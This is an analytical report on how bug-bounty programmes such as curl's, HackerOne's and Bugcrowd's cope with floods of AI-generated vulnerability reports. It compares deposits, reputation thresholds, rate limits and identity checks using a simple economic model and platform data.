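By the spring of 2026, the hours curl spent on checking per vulnerability were back to normal after a bad 2025, but the total workload had more than doubled. A perfect filter for false reports would have removed five sixths of the work in 2025. In 2026, it would still have left 50 hours a month, about the team's entire workload in 2025. The real figure would be higher, because the 50 hours exclude reports of ordinary bugs, which the filter would also remove but curl wants to fix.

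The estimate may also make 2026 look better than it was, because it uses the same checking time throughout. An expert can sometimes dismiss an invented function in minutes, but a detailed and technically correct report takes much longer to judge. Stenberg (2026) puts the time at hours to days per issue in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. He also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, sorting them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

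Ignoring every report written with AI, as people often advise Stenberg to do, would have saved curl a lot of time in 2025 and missed few real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) points out in *ignore the slop* that doing so in 2026 would mean ignoring nearly every report, including those describing real vulnerabilities, and leaving users exposed. curl also can't quietly drop trivial vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to give a real one a CVE, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign one.

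Requiring a working demonstration helps mainly with false reports. It would have stopped the HTTP/3 report, since nobody can demonstrate a crash in a function that doesn't exist. But AI tools now produce good demonstrations of real flaws with "just a prompt or two", so the rule does little to reduce the number of true reports. Some of these demonstrate flaws that involve combinations of settings no real program would ever use, so fixing them protects nobody.

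There are too few people to fix the flaws that valid reports identify. Stenberg has asked the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers, but he has little hope that they will. Google has pointed researchers to a scheme that pays for improvements to its open-source code, which is a sensible use of the money now that flaws are easy to find. Paying for accepted fixes also discourages reporters from pursuing trivial problems, if reviewers are willing to reject trivial fixes.

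AI developers would find it harder than curl does to get fixes from outsiders. A volunteer can correct curl's code and submit the change, but someone who finds a jailbreak in a commercial chatbot can't retrain the model and usually can't see the filters around it. If AI agents become as good at finding jailbreaks as they are at finding security flaws in curl, the developer's own staff will have to handle nearly all of the valid reports.

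## Deposits, reputation scores and limits on who may submit

A programme that gets more reports than it can read can act before reading them, by charging people for bad reports, turning away those with a poor record or limiting how many reports each person sends. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) compared these options in a mathematical model, when the worry was reports from automated scanners rather than chatbots.

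### Why reporters don't check their own work

In the model, a reporter spends *t* hours looking for flaws and *v* hours checking what turned up. The search produces *D*(*t*) possible flaws, a share φ of which are real, and the checking settles *I*(*v*) of them. The reporter drops those that prove false and sends everything else, which comes to φ·*D*(*t*) valid reports and (1 − φ)·(*D*(*t*) − *I*(*v*)) invalid ones. If each valid report earns *b* and an hour of the reporter's time is worth *W*, the reporter's gain is

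*b*·φ·*D*(*t*) − *W*·(*t* + *v*)

Checking takes time and never adds to the reward, so reporters do best by not checking. A higher reward makes them search longer, but they still don't check.

The researchers analysed three remedies. An accuracy threshold excludes anyone whose share of valid reports is too low, and a rate limit caps the number of reports per person. The third is called a validation reward, but the version they analysed deducts a fixed sum from the reporter's pay for each invalid report. In their numerical example, a fifth of possible flaws are real, and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing one. The table shows how much each remedy improved the programme's payoff.

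| Remedy | All reporters check efficiently | Some check much less efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best in the mixed group because people can respond to it differently. Fast checkers will check a lot, while slow checkers will accept a few deductions. A single accuracy threshold makes slow checkers waste time or leave. The rate limit was also easy to set badly, and setting it too strictly left the programme worse off than having no rule. If the bounty was too low, none of the remedies helped, and they could drive reporters away.

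These percentages depend on invented numbers, and the model leaves out reviewers' mistakes and people who open new accounts. A deduction also works only on people who are owed money. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) found that only 17.5% of the 31,754 people who submitted anything to Bugcrowd from 2012 to mid-2021 had ever earned a cash reward. A programme can charge the rest only by collecting the money in advance.

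### How large a deposit should be

Suppose the reporter pays a deposit *d* with each report and loses it if the programme rejects the report. The expected gain becomes

*p*·*b* − (1 − *p*)·*d* − *c*

which is positive only if *d* is less than (*p*·*b* − *c*)/(1 − *p*).

The invented bounty from the start of this report pays $500. An uninformed person with a chatbot has a 2% chance of being right and spends $2 worth of time, so they lose money on average if the deposit is above $8.16. An informed person has a 50% chance and spends $60, so they gain on average as long as the deposit is below $380. With a $25 deposit, the uninformed person expects to lose $16.50 per report and the informed person expects to make $177.50.

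Cutting the reward wouldn't separate the informed from the uninformed this way, because the informed would leave at $120, while the uninformed would keep sending reports until the reward fell below $100.

The deposit has to be smaller if reviewers wrongly reject good reports, so that informed people still submit, and larger if reviewers wrongly accept bad ones, so that uninformed people don't.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Uninformed stay out above | Informed stay out above |
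|---|---|---|
| None | $8 | $380 |
| Reject half of good reports | $3 | $87 |
| Accept a tenth of bad reports | $65 | $478 |
| Both of these | $58 | $129 |
| Reject three quarters of good reports, accept a fifth of bad ones | $123 | $68 |

In the last row, where reviewers can hardly tell good reports from bad, no deposit works because informed contributors leave before uninformed ones do. That case is extreme, but reports about a model's behaviour are harder to judge than reports of a program crashing, so an AI developer should be more cautious about deposits than a software company.

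The calculation also assumes that people know their chances. Stenberg thought many of the people sending slop to curl believed they were helping. Someone who trusts a chatbot and puts their chance at 50%, when it is really 2%, would accept a deposit of up to $496. A $25 deposit would stop them only after they had lost it a few times.

A deposit does little to reduce true reports of trivial flaws, which were curl's main problem by late 2026. It can also tempt a programme that keeps lost deposits to reject good reports. Giving the lost deposits to charity would remove that temptation, but the programme would then have to pay for checking reports from its own funds.

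### Charging for reports in practice

Laszka and colleagues trace the idea of charging reporters to Stuart Schechter's 2002 proposal that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. They thought charging testers would put off too many people and noted that nobody did it.

In May 2025 Stenberg wrote of people who sent AI slop, "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That August, in a message published by curl, he listed a deposit or contract as a third step, to try if changing platforms and dropping the reward didn't help enough.

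In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) explains why the project didn't charge people to submit reports. Taking payments from many countries is complicated, and disputes and refunds would add work for a team that was trying to reduce it. A charge would also keep out some people who had found real flaws. He had earlier called even a refundable fee "rather hostile" for an open-source project, and pointed out that neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting one. The first two objections are mostly administrative, and a platform could deal with them for all its clients, but the loss of real reports is harder to avoid.

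Code4rena is a platform for finding flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. According to Code4rena's *Bounties*, each submission requires a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The reporter gets the deposit back if the report is valid or describes something the client has chosen not to fix, and loses it if the report is invalid or spam. Payment across borders is less of a problem because people pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, which many smart-contract specialists already have but a curl contributor may not.

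Sherlock, which ran contests to audit smart contracts, replaced its penalty for invalid findings with two conditions for payment, according to its *Meeting the Payout Criteria*. Participants are paid only once they have submitted two valid findings and at least 20% of their findings are valid. Sherlock holds their earnings until then and pays them in full once they qualify. It was receiving hundreds of invalid findings in every contest. By 2026 Sherlock had labelled the contests deprecated.

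Sherlock needed the first condition because some people have many accounts. An account whose only finding happens to be valid has a perfect record. In the invented bounty, a person who sends ten reports from ten accounts at a cost of $20 can expect $100 if only the 20% rule applies. With both rules, ten reports from a single account bring in about $17 on average, less than the $20 cost. A cheat can still make a little money by abandoning every account whose first report fails and sending up to nine more reports from each of the few whose first report succeeds, but only if opening an account costs less than about a dollar.

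CodeHawks, another contest platform, has a similar rule. According to CodeHawks' *What is a finding?*, it disqualifies anyone whose findings are more than 85% invalid, so a participant with one valid finding and six invalid ones earns nothing.

### Scores and quotas on the large platforms

The general bounty platforms don't take deposits. They rely on a person's record, and they tightened their rules in 2026.

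HackerOne gives reporters a score called Signal, which reflects the quality of their past reports. Under *Signal Requirements*, each programme can set a minimum score between −1 and 7, based on the last 365 days. People below the minimum get three trial reports to use across all the programmes they don't qualify for. One confirmed report restores all three. If all three fail, they must wait up to 90 days, according to *Restricted from Submissions*. The previous version of this system gave back one report every 30 days whatever the outcome.

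Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* restricts people to six paid-programme reports a week if less than half of their recent ones were valid. New accounts can have only one report awaiting review at a time. Intigriti, a European platform, has a sliding scale:

| Share of last 20 reports that were valid | Reports allowed open at once |
|---|---|
| Five or fewer reports processed so far | 2 |
| Under 20% | 2 |
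| 20–40% | 3 |
| 40–60% | 5 |
| 60–80% | 7 |
| Above 80% | No limit |

Intigriti's *Submission limits (open submissions)* therefore treats a newcomer like someone who is wrong more than four times in five.

Limits of this kind work against a few people who each send many bad reports, but do little when many people send one each. In the invented bounty, 500 uninformed people sent one report each, so a limit of three would not have stopped any of them. A deposit would have deterred them all if they had known their chances of success.

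Real platforms have both kinds of sender. When HackerOne introduced its thresholds in 2016, it found that 10% of its hackers had submitted half of the invalid reports, according to its *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. Strict limits on those hackers could have prevented up to half of the invalid reports.

### Measured effects

None of these platforms appears to have published a figure that isolates the effect of a deposit, threshold or rate limit. The best-known reduction is HackerOne's drop in invalid reports from 54% to about 25%, but most of it came before the thresholds and rate limits that Laszka and colleagues credit for it. HackerOne wrote in its launch announcement that earlier measures had already cut invalid reports by about half, leaving 28%.

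The 2026 changes are no easier to judge. Lee (2026), a HackerOne vice president, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the company received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier. Lee says the ratio of good reports to bad was improving, but gives no figure for it. In the same months HackerOne also began checking identities, hired more reviewers and had AI agents close clear-cut reports, so any of these could explain an improvement.

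There is better evidence on the strictest limit, admitting only people the programme has invited. In Zrahia and colleagues' data, the odds that a submission described a new, valid flaw were 1.8 times as high in invitation-only programmes as in open ones. The difference partly reflects who was invited. People who submitted to invitation-only programmes had already found 97 unique flaws on average, compared with 11 for those who submitted to open ones.

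They also followed 86 programmes that switched from closed to open. Each gained about 23 submissions a week, including six new flaws and seven duplicates of known ones. At $50 to check a submission, and roughly four extra submissions for each extra flaw, that comes to about $190 per flaw. Much of the increase faded within three or four weeks. Opening up was probably worth the money for most of these companies, but the data end before chatbots could draft reports. If the same six flaws now arrived among 200 extra submissions, the checking would cost almost $1,700 per flaw.

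### New accounts and old reputations

Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation penalties were only a mild threat to experienced users and almost no threat to new ones, because anyone can escape a bad record by opening a new account.

Bugcrowd saw the same thing on a larger scale in 2026. Large numbers of bad reports came from new or rotating accounts, and some people used several accounts to get round bans. Bugcrowd now requires a live selfie and a government identity document before anyone can submit to a paid programme, as its *Verifying Your Identity* explains. HackerOne also requires identity checks for paid bounties, and both companies leave unpaid programmes open to everyone.

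Bugcrowd linked a number of the offending accounts to security companies that seemed to want its verdicts, rather than the reward, to train AI systems. They appeared to be sending thin reports from many accounts to learn which reports its reviewers accepted. Such a company gains something even from a rejection. If it lost a $25 deposit, it would still get an expert's judgement for half the $50 that a check costs in the hypothetical bounty, so the deposit would have to cover the full cost of checking to deter it.

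Deposits have an advantage over reputation scores here, since a person with a hundred accounts has to pay a hundred deposits. A person with a good score, by contrast, can use it up on bad submissions. Under Sherlock's 20% rule, someone with 20 valid findings and no invalid ones could submit 80 worthless findings before losing the right to be paid, which makes an old account worth buying. AlgorithmWatch's reporters found a trade in verified accounts on annotation platforms that an identity check at sign-up did not prevent. Bugcrowd's posts describe duplicate accounts rather than purchased ones, but stricter limits on new accounts will make established ones more valuable. Calculating scores over a short, recent period helps, because a buyer can't rely on a record from years ago.

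### What newcomers lose

A limit on who may submit can quickly become a ban on newcomers, as happened at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. Its security team received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, which was more than it could handle. The team then required a Signal score of at least 1.0 but still let new researchers submit. On 19 February it also barred researchers with no score, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They can still contact the team through the chat service Slack, which is awkward but gives someone with an important finding a way to report it.

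GitHub (2026) kept its bounty open to newcomers but cut what it pays them. Since 27 July, a critical flaw has earned $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in a permanent invitation-only one. Researchers qualify for the invitation-only programme with one critical finding, two high-severity, four medium or seven low ones. This is a good way to keep proven researchers, but a newcomer who finds a critical flaw gets at most a third of what an invited researcher would, unless GitHub adds a discretionary bonus.

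Trial reports are a reasonable compromise for skilled newcomers. Someone whose reports each have a 50% chance of being valid has a 12.5% chance of failing all three trials, compared with 94% for someone whose reports each have a 2% chance. If reviewers wrongly reject half of valid reports, though, the skilled newcomer's risk of a 90-day wait rises to 42%. On HackerOne, a report that reviewers close as informative doesn't restore a trial, so an honest person who reports real but harmless bugs can also run out of trials.

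Mistaken rejections especially hurt people who can't easily contest them. According to Code4rena's *Post-Judging QA*, the number of comments a participant may make about a ruling depends on their accuracy score. This limits frivolous complaints, but it probably gives people with low scores fewer chances to correct the mistaken rulings that lowered their scores.

A newcomer can build a record in unpaid programmes, but that takes time. In the invented bounty, an informed person needs to submit two reports on average to get one accepted, which is $120 worth of unpaid work. A $25 deposit costs the same person an average of $12.50 per report. Deposits are therefore cheaper for skilled newcomers who have the money, but trial reports are better for those who don't. Five reports awaiting review would tie up $125 in deposits, which could be a serious obstacle for a student in a poor country.

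Neither rule suits someone who is still learning what a good report looks like. Dustin Farley, the highest known earner from the OLMo bounty, had his first report returned and needed several rounds of advice. If he had lost $25 or one of his three trials each time a report was returned, he might well have stopped on the first morning. A programme could refund the deposit when a report is honest but incomplete, and let the person revise it without using up another trial. Reviewers would have to read each report to judge this, so the rules would save them less time.
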